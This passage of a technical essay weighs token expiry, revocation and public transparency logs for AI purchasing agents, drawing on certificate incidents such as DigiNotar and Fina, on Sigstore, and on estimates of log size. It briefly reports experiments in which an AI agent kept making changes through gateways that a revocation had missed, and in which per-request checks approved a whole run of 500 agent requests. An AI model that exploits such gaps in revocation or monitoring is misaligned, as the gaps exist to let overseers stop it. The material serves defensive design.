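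With introspection, the supplier sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is still active. This adds little load for an agent that places 12 orders an hour, but an agent that acts twice a second would cause 7,200 queries an hour. If the supplier reuses each answer for a minute, it sends at most 60 queries an hour for each token, but it may accept a revoked token for up to a minute. *Provable Authority* sensibly suggests basing the maximum age of an answer on the risk of the transaction. The supplier could use a one-minute-old answer for a stock check and ask again before accepting an order.

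Deochake criticizes introspection for failing open, meaning the supplier accepts tokens when the authorization server does not respond, as browsers did with certificates. A supplier can refuse orders instead, but then the authorization server has to be available for every order, which removes the main advantage of a self-contained token.

A status list assigns each credential one bit, which the issuer changes to revoke the credential. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The supplier downloads the list at intervals and looks up each token itself, so the number of downloads doesn't rise with the number of orders and the issuer doesn't learn which tokens the supplier checks. The delay before the supplier sees a revocation depends mostly on the download interval. Deochake gives the delay as seconds to minutes in one comparison and up to an hour in another.

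Pushed signals avoid both constant queries and long intervals. Under the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security events between organizations, the manufacturer's identity server can send the supplier a signed message that a session has ended, or the supplier can collect such messages. The supplier then has to inform every server that checks tokens.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when that last step fails. They set up eight gateways, servers that check an agent's authority before letting it use a tool. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. They blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways, then ended the agent's session at the identity server. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the sender to have succeeded. The four cut-off gateways still accepted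 all of the calls assigned to them, 112 of the 225 in total, and each call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

The proportion, just under half, follows from the experiment's design, which sent 112 calls to the cut-off gateways, so it does not estimate how often signals fail. More importantly, the sender could not tell the difference. In a further experiment, an AI agent chose its own actions. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. When part of the path was blocked, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a company should treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed enforcement and a separate check shows no further effects.

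No method can get new information to a gateway that is permanently cut off, so only the token's expiry limits the damage there.

### When revocation shortens exposure

Revoking an access token helps only if the revocation reaches the services that accept the token before the token expires. When it does, the token's usable life is shortened by its remaining lifetime minus the propagation delay. With a 5-minute delay, revoking a token that has 20 minutes left prevents 15 minutes of use, and revoking one that has 3 minutes left prevents none.

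The manufacturer does not know in advance how much of a token's lifetime will remain when it discovers a problem. Suppose it discovers the problem at a random moment in the life of a token that lasts *L*, and revocation takes effect after a delay *d* shorter than *L*. Revocation then helps in a fraction (*L* − *d*)/*L* of cases, and in those cases it ends the token (*L* − *d*)/2 earlier than expiry would, on average. Averaged over all cases, the time saved is the product of the two, (*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*).

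| Propagation delay | Average saving with a 5-minute token | Average saving with an 8-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 min 25 s | Almost 4 h |
| 1 minute | 1 min 36 s | 3 h 59 min |
| 10 minutes | Nothing | 3 h 50 min |
| 36 hours | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row is roughly how long a revocation takes to reach Firefox on the web.

Whether the time saved by revocation justifies the expense depends on how much damage the agent can do in that time. At the earlier limits of 12 orders an hour and €500 an order, an intruder can spend €100 a minute. With a one-minute delay, revocation saves an average of €160 with the five-minute token and about €23,900 with the eight-hour token. Few companies would set up a signaling service with every supplier to save €160, so the manufacturer can reasonably let this agent's five-minute tokens expire. An eight-hour token needs revocation, but a status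 list that the supplier downloads every ten minutes would work nearly as well as a pushed signal, because the added delay hardly reduces the saving.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* estimates that an agent making 100 calls a second can make about 6,000 calls during a one-minute revocation delay. It could make 30,000 before a five-minute token expired. For an agent this fast, revocation within seconds may be worth having even with five-minute tokens, although a limit on operations or total value would still work if the revocation signal were lost.

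The same comparison works for queued orders, using the time until the order takes effect instead of the token's remaining lifetime. A cancellation that takes ten minutes arrives in time if a worker will process the order in two hours, but if the worker will process it in ten seconds, the manufacturer will probably have to send the bolts back. The token's lifetime doesn't show whether there is still time to cancel, because an order placed with a five-minute token can wait in a queue for days.

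These savings all depend on the agent being unable to get another token. Suppose the manufacturer discovers on day 3 of the ten-day grant that an intruder controls the agent. If nobody can revoke the grant, the intruder has seven more days, whatever the token lifetime. The intruder would need about 2,000 renewals with five-minute tokens or about 21 with eight-hour tokens, and could spend about €1 million in either case.

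If the manufacturer revokes the grant, the authorization server refuses the next renewal and only the current access token remains valid. This takes effect almost at once because the same server cancels the grant and issues the tokens. The intruder can then spend at most another €500 with a five-minute token, or €48,000 with an eight-hour token. If the manufacturer can also revoke the access token within a minute, the eight-hour figure falls to about €100. The grant therefore has to be revocable in both cases, but revoking the access token makes a large difference only when it lasts eight hours.

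Revoking the grant means closing every route to a new token, including starting over with the agent's SVID. The manufacturer also needs a complete list of the agent's grants, including those an outside vendor holds on its behalf. In the Drift breach, Workday could cut off the vendor's access the day it heard about the problem, without waiting for Salesloft.

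## What a public log adds when credentials expire quickly

A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and in 2011 the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar did not know about all the certificates its systems had issued. An intruder entered its network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it had found, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August, someone published a false certificate for Google's websites that DigiNotar had missed. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) found in *Black Tulip*, their report on the breach for the Dutch government, that attackers had used this certificate for weeks to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

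The investigators identified 531 false certificates but warned that there might be more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers that issued the certificates. The intruder had taken over all eight servers and tampered with the logs, so the investigators could not rule out other false certificates just because the logs showed no sign of them. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records.

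Google caught the attack because it used pinning, where software accepts only particular certificates for a site. Cloudflare points out that pinning doesn't scale to the whole web. In 2013, a team at Google developed Certificate Transparency so that website owners would no longer have to rely on the CA's own records.

### How browsers make logging compulsory

Before issuing a website certificate, a CA sends a preliminary version, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The CA normally copies the SCTs into the final certificate, so a browser can check them without contacting anyone. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The SCTs must come from at least two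 different operators. Chrome rejects a public CA's certificate that lacks the required SCTs. If an intruder takes over a CA and issues a certificate that Chrome will accept, the victim can therefore find it in a log.

For years, Chrome rejected unlogged certificates but did not forbid CAs from issuing them. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required CAs to log each precertificate before issuing the certificate. Neither rule applies to a company's internal CA. If the manufacturer wanted the same protection for its agents, its suppliers would have to refuse unlogged credentials themselves and keep an up-to-date list of acceptable logs. Chrome gets a new list every day and stops rejecting unlogged certificates if its copy is more than 70 days old.

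An SCT is only a promise to publish a certificate, and under the older log design the operator has up to 24 hours to keep it. Operators sometimes miss that deadline, and Cloudflare's logs had a long outage in November 2023 when their data center lost power. In the newer design, the log assigns the entry its place before returning an SCT, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* gives these logs at most one minute to publish the entry. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains that the shorter limit supports rapid detection. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). But Chrome said it would accept new logs of the older design through at least 2026, so a 24-hour delay remains possible.

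### Twelve certificates that went unnoticed

Logging delay is often the smallest part of the time it takes to detect a bad certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver. Fina issued the first on 18 February 2024 and the last on 26 August 2025. Someone reported them on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate and six days after the last. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before its staff noticed a message on a public mailing list on 3 September. The next morning, Fina revoked the three certificates that were still valid.

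Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. It also said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service.

Cloudflare missed these certificates for a year and a half, even though it runs public logs and a monitoring service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also didn't filter out enough of the many legitimate certificates it obtains, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many alerts to review. A company with thousands of agents, each renewing its credentials every few minutes, would have a much worse problem unless software compared each log entry with a list of approved grants.

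Cloudflare calls the discovery "a lucky one". Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did, and most software that looks up internet addresses does not require SCTs. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked with some of that software.

The logs were much more useful once people knew which CA to look at. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) listed the three valid certificates on Mozilla's security mailing list. By the next day, other readers had found what looked like another unauthorized certificate, for an address assigned to Oracle, along with others for private network addresses and names containing spaces.

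Fina's certificates were valid for a year. If they had been valid for only 160 hours, all but the most recent would have expired before someone raised the alarm, and that one would have expired about 18 hours later. Short lifetimes would have removed most of the exposure, but they would not have revealed that Fina was issuing certificates without checking who controlled the address.

### Five failures compared

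The table shows how the three controls apply to the purchasing agent, assuming that the log records every credential the issuer creates but not how those credentials are used.

| Failure | Expiry | Revocation | Public log of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an access token | Ends the copy within one lifetime | Ends it sooner if someone notices in time | Contains only the expected entry |
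| The issuer gives the agent's authority to the wrong program | Does little while the program can renew | Ends the grant once someone notices | Contains an entry that the manufacturer can't account for |
| An intruder controls the issuer | Does little while the intruder can sign | Works only if suppliers stop trusting the issuer's key | Exposes false grants if suppliers refuse unlogged ones |
| The agent does harm within its permitted scope | Limits how long it can continue without renewal | Ends the grant once someone notices | Contains nothing unusual |
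| The companies later dispute who authorized an order | Doesn't help, and can make old signatures harder to check | Helps only by dating the end of the grant | Shows that the grant existed, but not who placed the order |

A thief who steals the agent's refresh token is easier to spot in the log than one who copies an access token, because each exchange of the refresh token for a new access token adds an entry. If the agent normally renews once an hour and the log starts showing two entries an hour, someone monitoring the log has reason to investigate.

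Expiry is weakest against a compromised issuer. An intruder who controls the authorization server can create a fresh token whenever the last one expires. Removing the intruder may not be enough, because they could already have signed credentials that only become valid later. A computer can quickly sign 55 certificates of 160 hours each, enough to cover a year, or 2,880 five-minute tokens, enough to cover ten days. A supplier that checks only the signature and the dates can't tell that the issuer signed today's token last week.

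DigiNotar's intruder left no traces in its network after 24 July, and the large attack on Google users took place in August. Seven-day certificates would have expired by the end of July, so a short lifetime could well have prevented the attack. But an intruder who knew about the limit could have signed a series of certificates with later start dates.

Ordinary revocation is also unreliable here. If the supplier checks a token's status with the manufacturer's authorization server, the intruder can make the server report it as active. The supplier then has to stop trusting the issuer's key, which also cuts off every legitimate agent until the manufacturer sets up a new key. If the supplier refuses any token without proof of logging, the intruder has to enter the false tokens in a public log, where the manufacturer can see them. If the intruder entered them all at once, a monitor would find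 thousands of tokens dated in the future. The intruder could instead enter each one shortly before using it.

A log of grants is no help when an agent does harm with permissions it is supposed to have. If the purchasing agent may order bolts and orders far too many, the log contains only a correct entry for that permission. Even a system that approves each action can miss this kind of harm. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a test with a series of 500 financial requests, each acceptable on its own. A system that judged each request separately approved all 500, while one that also used a record of the agent's recent actions let only two through without further approval.

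### When the alert arrives after expiry

Suppose the faulty rule at the manufacturer's authorization server gives the contractor's program a five-minute token at 09:00, and the public log takes the full 24 hours to publish the entry. The token expires at 09:05, almost a day before a monitor can see the entry, so the alert comes too late for anyone to stop that token.

If the program collects a new token every five minutes, 288 tokens will have expired by 09:00 the next day, but the alert can still lead someone to stop the next one. Ending the grant then cuts the program off within five minutes. The log also shows what else was issued under the faulty rule, perhaps including tokens for other programs that nobody had thought to check. The manufacturer can compare these entries with the supplier's orders to decide which orders to cancel. The full list may take another day, because tokens issued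 just before the alert can also take 24 hours to appear in the log.

A faster log can greatly reduce the loss. At the earlier limits of 12 orders an hour and €500 an order, the program could spend about €144,000 during a 24-hour delay. If the log publishes the entry within a minute and the monitor checks every minute, the manufacturer can find out by 09:02. Blocking the next renewal then limits the loss to about €500. This assumes that software compares the entry with the approved grants and blocks the renewal automatically; if alerts go to a mailbox that someone checks once a week, a faster log makes little difference.

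The 24-hour promise causes a second problem for short-lived credentials. If a supplier accepts an SCT, a five-minute token can be used and expire before the log has to contain it. If the log's operator never adds the entry, the supplier can prove this only if it kept the SCT. For tokens this short, it would be better to require an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log. Newer logs can usually add an entry within a second or two, so this would barely delay an agent that renews a little early.

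But the agent then can't renew without a working log. Chrome requires a log to be available 99% of the time over 90 days, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime. An agent that renews a five-minute token after 75% of its lifetime has only 75 seconds left to get a new one, so the issuer would need several logs to choose from, as CAs have. The manufacturer could instead log the ten-day standing grant once and let the agent renew under it, but the log wouldn't show individual renewals.

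### Why Sigstore logs certificates that last ten minutes

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, already combines very short-lived credentials with public logs. A developer signs a program so that users can check who released it and that nobody has altered it. Users may install the program years after the signing certificate has expired. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service avoids revocation by issuing short-lived certificates and uses the logs to show that each signature was made while its certificate was valid.

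1. The developer signs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which supplies an identity token. An automated system can use an SVID instead.
2. The signing software creates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA.
3. Fulcio checks the token, enters a certificate in a public log and returns it to the developer. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
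4. The software signs the program. A separate timestamp authority then signs a statement of when that signature existed.
5. The software enters the signature and certificate in a second public log, called Rekor. It never saves the private key to disk.

A user's software later checks the signature, confirms that the log contains it, and compares the timestamp with the ten-minute period when the certificate was valid. If the timestamp falls within that period, it doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired. Without a timestamp, developers would need certificates that lasted months or years and would have to re-sign old releases periodically.

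The scheme depends on accurate timestamps. With a forged timestamp, a thief who has an old private key could sign a malicious program today and make the signature appear to date from before the certificate expired. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that the first version of Rekor took the time from its own clock and did not include it in the log's tree of hashes. Rekor's operator could therefore have changed the time without detection. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the current version leaves timestamps to a separate service.

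Users' software also has to enforce logging. Sigstore requires that software to reject any certificate that is not in the log, so a thief who takes over someone's account can't use a false certificate without creating an entry. A flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing and checking tool, weakened a similar check on signatures. According to *CVE-2026-22703 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, older versions accepted a Rekor entry unrelated to the program being checked. An attacker with a stolen identity could attach any existing entry and keep the new signature out of Rekor. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the problem.

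A correct log entry doesn't show that the project's owner approved the release. In May 2026, attackers took an identity token from the memory of a software project's release system and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, found that the packages carried valid records naming the right project and release process. VentureBeat reported that another 633 malicious versions passed the same kind of check on 19 May, after attackers had taken over a developer's account.

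Every false release signed through Sigstore leaves a public entry in the victim's name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that notifies developers of new signatures for their software. A developer who had no release planned can recognize the entry as false, though perhaps not before people have installed the package. This works because Sigstore logs signatures as well as certificates.

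### Proving who placed an order

Sigstore's problem with old signatures will also arise for agents that sign orders or contracts. When an agent uses an access token, the supplier only needs to know whether the token is valid at that moment. But if the buyer and supplier argue in 2029 about an order for 4,000 bolts that the agent signed in 2026, the supplier has to prove that the agent's credential was valid when it signed.

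A bearer token is poor evidence for this because the supplier receives a copy with the first order and could have written further orders itself. A DPoP proof is better because it requires the agent's private key, but it doesn't cover the number of bolts. One method that Kasselman and colleagues recommend signs a hash of the message's content together with the agent's identity token, which ties the agent's key to the quantity ordered. The supplier can also sign its reply, which gives the manufacturer a receipt.

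If the agent's certificate lasts an hour, the supplier should keep the signed order, the certificate, the issuer's public key from that period, and a timestamp from a service that neither company controls. Without the timestamp, the manufacturer could argue that someone found the agent's old key and signed the order after the certificate had expired. A one-year certificate would not solve this problem, because it would also have expired by 2029.

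The signature shows that the agent's key was used to approve the order, but not that the head of purchasing had authorized the agent to place it. To show that, the companies need the standing grant as it was on that day, including its spending limit, and evidence that nobody wrote or changed it afterward. An entry in a public log can supply that evidence, even if it contains only a hash of the grant. Sigstore's *Rekor* lists non-repudiation, which means preventing someone from later denying what they signed, among the uses of its log. A court may still have to decide whether the manufacturer is bound by its agent's mistake.

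### Why audit records can stay private

AIMS recommends short-lived credentials but requires tamper-evident audit records. These records must include the agent, the action, the decision, the risk assessment behind the decision, and an identifier that links related events. Investigators should be able to use them to reconstruct a whole task, including steps at other companies. The draft leaves the retention period to each deployment's security policy and doesn't require anyone to publish the records.

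The records don't need to be public. They exist so that the manufacturer can investigate its own agents, and the people who need them already have access or can get it. Detecting tampering doesn't require publication either. The manufacturer can combine each day's records into a Merkle tree and send the root to its auditor, who can then check whether the records have changed. The auditor has to keep the root somewhere the manufacturer can't change it, because an intruder who controls both the records and the only copy of the root can replace them together. DigiNotar's logs failed for a similar reason.

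Publishing an agent's grants would also reveal sensitive business information. Access tokens name the supplier, so a competitor reading the log could learn who supplies the manufacturer and when it adds a new supplier. Transaction tokens could reveal the amounts. Kasselman and colleagues recommend minimizing the sensitive information in tokens and logging identifiers or hashes instead of full tokens.

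Hashes only partly solve this problem. If the manufacturer deals with forty suppliers, a competitor can calculate the hash of each name and see which ones appear in the log. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it prevents such guessing, but also prevents an outside monitor from finding the entries it needs. The number and timing of the entries remain visible in either case.

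For two companies under contract, a public log may add little. The supplier already records every order, and the manufacturer can compare those records with its own. If the supplier also notifies the manufacturer whenever an unfamiliar agent places an order, the manufacturer will learn about an impostor without a log. This depends on the supplier's honesty and on somebody reading the notification, but a public log also needs an attentive reader, as the Fina case shows.

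### When companies don't trust each other's records

A private record is less convincing to someone who suspects the company that keeps it. Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* describes a developer whose private log could produce inclusion and consistency proofs, but who found that "nobody trusts my log server". An auditor who had saved an earlier root could detect later changes, but a new auditor had nothing to compare the current log with. The developer moved the records to Rekor, which independent monitors had been watching all along.

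In Fernandez's design, each bank signs its records of agents' permissions, so another bank can check a record with the first bank's public key, without trusting its computers. But a signature shows only that the bank made that record. The bank could have left out other records or signed two versions that contradict each other.

The manufacturer and supplier could exchange roots every day instead. Neither could then change an old entry without the other noticing. In a dispute, the manufacturer would reveal only the relevant grant and its inclusion proof. To prevent omissions, the supplier could refuse any grant that arrives without an inclusion proof. An independent witness that signs each root would also satisfy an auditor who arrived later. Sigstore plans to add witnesses to Rekor, which companies can also run privately.

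This keeps the records confidential and works well for settling disputes, but it does not help a company find grants it does not know about. If a compromised issuer creates a false grant, the manufacturer can find that grant only if it can read the entry or recognize its own name there. Private logs are therefore weakest where one issuer serves many organizations. On the hosting platforms that Carleton describes, outside services accept agents they have never seen before, so an intruder at the platform could invent an agent for the platform's customer Acme, and Acme's own audit records would contain no sign of it.

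A public log could deal with this case without publishing everything. Each entry could name Acme but hide the agent, the service and the permissions behind a hash that includes a random value. Acme would count the entries in its name and ask the platform to account for any that didn't match its own records. Competitors would still learn how often Acme's agents receive grants, and Acme may reasonably decide that this reveals too much. The outside services would also have to refuse unlogged grants, because otherwise the intruder could leave the false one out of the log.

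## How many log entries short lifetimes create

A public log of Acme's credentials would also have to keep up with its agents. If an issuer logs every credential it creates, each renewal adds an entry, so the log grows even when the agents do no work. The rate follows from a simple formula:

entries per hour = active credentials ÷ hours between renewals

An active credential is one that its holder will renew. An agent with separate access tokens for ten suppliers has ten active credentials. A token that the agent has already replaced doesn't count, even if it hasn't expired. Halving the lifetime halves the time between renewals, which doubles the number of entries.

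### The estimate for websites

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the web. It is an IETF draft by engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the open-source company Geomys, and it proposes a new kind of certificate that takes fewer resources to log. The draft uses figures from 9 June 2025, when CAs issued about 444,000 certificates an hour and the Certificate Transparency logs contained about 2.1 billion unexpired ones. It assumes that every certificate lasts seven days and that websites renew after 75% of that time, or every 126 hours. Dividing 2.1 billion by 126 gives about 17 million new certificates an hour, 38 times the rate in June 2025. The same calculation for Let's Encrypt alone, with 558 million active certificates, gives 4.4 million an hour.

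The 2.1 billion figure is the number of unexpired certificates in the logs, from all CAs. One certificate can cover several names and one website can use several certificates, so this differs from the number of websites. The figure also includes certificates that have already been replaced, which makes the estimate too high. If every site renewed a 90-day certificate after 60 days, it would have one and a half unexpired certificates on average. Only 1.4 billion of the 2.1 billion would then be in use, and seven-day lifetimes would produce about 11 million entries an hour instead of 17 million. However, the web has grown since June 2025, which raises the figure again. The estimate is rough, but it is good enough to show that logs would have to grow more than tenfold.

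These figures come from the July 2026 version of the draft. The working group's page, the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, lists a newer version from 1 November. Nobody has scheduled seven-day certificates for the whole web, but a 47-day limit is due in 2029, and for that limit the same method gives about 2.5 million an hour.

### A million agents

The table assumes that a platform runs a million agents, each with one credential that is renewed after 75% of its lifetime. Filippo Valsorda, who designed the newer kind of certificate log, reports in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) that compressed copies of website logs took up about 12.2 gigabytes for every 16.8 million entries, or about 730 bytes each. The table uses this figure to estimate storage, although an agent's token could be somewhat smaller or larger than a website certificate.

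| What the log records | Time between entries for one agent | Entries per hour | Storage per year, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5-minute token | 3 min 45 s | 16 million | 102 TB |
| Every 1-hour token | 45 min | 1.3 million | 8.5 TB |
| Every 90-day grant | 67.5 days | About 620 | 4 GB |
| Every action, at 12 an hour | 5 min | 12 million | 77 TB |
| Every action, at two a second | Half a second | 7.2 billion | 46,000 TB |

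A million agents using five-minute tokens would create about as many log entries as the whole web would with seven-day certificates. If each agent dealt with ten suppliers and needed a separate token for each, the agents would create 160 million entries an hour.

How much logging tokens adds to logging actions depends on how busy the agents are. An agent that places 12 orders an hour renews its five-minute token more often than it places orders, so its tokens create more log entries than its orders do. An agent that acts twice a second performs 450 actions between renewals, so logging its tokens adds only 0.2% to the entries the company already records. But each company keeps its own private record of actions, while a public log combines all companies' token entries for every monitor to download.

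The formula assumes that agents keep running. An agent that runs for two minutes to do a single task needs a token however long tokens last, so a company that starts a million such agents an hour will create a million log entries an hour even with 24-hour tokens.

### Certificate logs in 2026

The public logs of website certificates were growing quickly before certificate lifetimes began to fall. In *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*, Willison (2025) quotes Aas as saying that Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day in September 2018 and often ten million a day by late 2025. Ten million a day is about 417,000 an hour, close to the hourly rate for all CAs combined in June 2025.

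In mid-2026, a Cloudflare dashboard showed 5.5 billion entries in the company's Nimbus2026 log, which was growing by 610,000 an hour. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed 1.5 billion entries in a log run by the CA Sectigo and growth of 428,000 an hour. Adding the two rates would count many certificates twice, because CAs send each certificate to at least two logs and other parties copy entries between logs. Some CAs submit both the precertificate and the finished certificate. Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) therefore measured how CAs use the logs by counting the SCTs in new certificates rather than measuring each log's growth.

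Logs of the original design keep their entries in a database. Aas put Let's Encrypt's annual cloud bill for these logs at nearly seven figures. Each log covering half a year took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes. Much of the problem came from parties trying to download a whole log, who repeatedly overloaded the database. When Let's Encrypt limited their requests, they fell behind and took longer to find bad certificates. Cloudflare explains that if a log accepts entries faster than it can add them to its tree, the backlog can also grow until the log misses its 24-hour deadline for adding them.

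The newer design, called a static log, replaces the database with ordinary files. Each file, or tile, contains 256 entries or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. A full tile never changes, so the operator can compress it, put it in cheap storage and let a content delivery network serve copies. A reader who wants an inclusion proof downloads the relevant tiles and computes the proof from them, whereas older logs had to compute a separate proof for every certificate. A static log adds each entry to its tree before returning an SCT, so the CA waits slightly longer, but no backlog can build up of certificates that have SCTs and aren't yet in the tree.

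The savings appear to be large. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* says that Geomys's static log costs $10,000 a year to run, including hardware and bandwidth, and that one server is enough. In figures updated in June 2026, Valsorda recommends 1 to 3 terabytes of storage and reports that the log was sending 400 to 800 megabits a second, compared with 1 to 2 gigabits for older logs. The log operator IPng (2025) says the design can handle thirty times the current issuance at 2 to 10% of the cost.

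MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the cost argument for static logs. MerkleMap, which monitors the logs and refuses to support static ones, calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service costs $27,600 a year, and that a suitable database should cost no more than $200,000 in the cloud or $20,000 on dedicated hardware. The objection has some merit, because Geomys uses its own hardware and Let's Encrypt was renting from a cloud provider, so part of the price difference may be unrelated to the logs' design. But it does not address the overloaded databases, which harmed monitoring more than the cost did.

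CAs have been slow to switch to static logs. Valsorda found that Let's Encrypt began to prefer them on 27 March 2026, but that Google's CA, Sectigo, GoDaddy and DigiCert still used older logs. Google's CA expected to start submitting to static logs in the second half of the year. Sectigo chose logs from a fixed list that its staff updated by hand. Rob Stradling, who was building a replacement for that list at Sectigo, noted that Apple still required an SCT from at least one older log.

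A million agents with five-minute tokens would be a heavy load even for the new design. They would submit about 4,400 certificates a second. Existing logs receive roughly 300 a second, according to transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, which presents another program for running static logs.

### The burden on monitors

A monitor has to read entries at least as fast as the log adds them. At 16 million an hour and 730 bytes each, that means downloading 26 megabits a second, or 280 gigabytes a day. A specialist service can afford this, but it makes little sense for a manufacturer with ten agents, which would read 100,000 entries for every one of its own. Most companies would have to pay a service to search for them, as many website owners do. Valsorda hopes that indexes whose answers readers can verify will eventually reduce the number of parties that have to read everything.

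Slow logs already cause problems for revocation. In the discussion of Valsorda's dashboard, John Schanck explained that Mozilla's CRLite can report on a certificate only after the deadline for adding it to one of the logs that accepted it has passed. That deadline comes much sooner with a static log. Mozilla was also struggling to keep up with several older logs run by DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. Schanck warned that CRLite includes a certificate "slowly, if at all" if its SCTs all come from those logs.

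Copying a log can be hard when its operator limits how fast readers can download it. On 26 May 2026, the certificate authority DigiCert announced that it would switch off a group of old logs on 4 June (Roos, 2026). Volunteers had already saved most of them, but not two that covered the second half of 2025. Valsorda calculated that copying each would take four million requests, or a month and a half at one request a second. The day before the deadline, DigiCert agreed to delay shutting down those two and raised its limit to five requests a second per server. Valsorda opened many connections at once and finished both downloads by 8 June. DigiCert promised to give more notice in future.

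### Ways to shrink the log, and what they cost

Logging only the standing grant and any changes to it creates the fewest entries. For a million agents with 90-day grants, renewals create about 620 entries an hour. Changes could outnumber renewals. If companies adjusted each grant once a week, the changes would add about 6,000 entries an hour, which is still less than a thousandth of what five-minute tokens would create.

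If only grants are logged, a thief who used a stolen refresh token would leave no extra entries, and an intruder who controlled the issuer could sign extra tokens under an existing grant. The supplier can partly address this by requiring every token to refer to a logged grant and refusing tokens that exceed its limits. If the grant also contains a hash of the agent's public key, the supplier can refuse tokens tied to any other key, so an intruder would have to steal the agent's key as well. The agent would then need a key that lasts as long as the grant, whereas SPIFFE supplies a new one with each SVID.

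Batching leaves the number of entries unchanged but lets one signature cover many of them. If the issuer closes a batch every two seconds, a million agents with five-minute tokens would put about 8,900 entries in each. The issuer could then sign the root of the batch instead of 8,900 tokens. An agent would wait one second on average for its batch to close, plus the time to collect signatures. The delay matters mainly to newly started agents, and a company that starts a new agent for every task would face the delay on every task.

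Storing a hash of each public key instead of the key makes log entries smaller. Today this would save little, but keys and signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger. In ML-DSA-44, one of the new US standard schemes, a public key is 1,312 bytes and a signature is 2,420. Current logs store both, so each entry would grow by several kilobytes. A hash is 32 bytes, and the log can leave out the signature if the issuer signs whole batches. A website's owner can still recognize an unfamiliar key by its hash, and GitGuardian could still match leaked keys to certificates, since it searched by hash. Researchers who look for weak keys need the full keys, so they would have to collect them from each website. For agents the saving is smaller, since a token that uses DPoP already contains only a hash of the agent's key.

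Deleting old entries limits how much a log has to store. At 16 million entries an hour, a log needs about 8.4 terabytes to keep a month of entries and 102 terabytes to keep a year. The operator can delete the oldest entries from a Merkle tree without changing its root, as long as it keeps enough hashes to connect the remaining entries to the root. But the deleted entries can no longer serve as evidence. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a log that keeps entries for six months after they expire, so monitors must check them within that time. Fina's first unauthorized certificate expired in February 2025, so under a six-month rule the log could have deleted it about two weeks before anyone raised the alarm.

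If a log deletes entries six months after expiry, the entry for a five-minute token is gone about six months after issue, which is too soon for a dispute that may arise years later. A supplier that might need the evidence should save the entry, its inclusion proof and the signed root when it accepts the order. These remain valid after the log deletes its copy. But the supplier can't save entries it never knew about, so deletion most harms investigations of an issuer that has cheated for a long time.

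Splitting logs by date has much the same effect as deletion. Each part, or shard, accepts only certificates that expire within a particular period, often six months. When the period ends, the operator can switch off the whole shard. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced this for the 2025 shards of Let's Encrypt's older logs. But monitors then have more logs to find and follow. The largest six-month shard so far contained 1.93 billion entries. A million agents with five-minute tokens would create two billion in just over five days, so an operator would need about 70 shards a year to keep them to that size. The shutdowns also need coordination. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* warned that operators had switched off logs before browsers formally retired them, and that this could one day leave monitors unable to see certificates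 that browsers still trust.

### Issuing a certificate by logging it

Merkle Tree Certificates combine batching, hashing and deletion. The CA keeps its own log instead of relying on other organizations' logs, and it certifies an entry by adding it to a tree and then signing the tree.

1. A website requests a certificate, and the CA checks that the applicant controls the name, as it does now.
2. The CA adds an entry to its own append-only log. The entry contains the website's name, the dates and a hash of the public key.
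3. The CA signs the root of the whole tree. By signing, it takes responsibility for every entry in the tree. It also signs one or two smaller trees that cover the newest entries, which keeps the inclusion proofs short.
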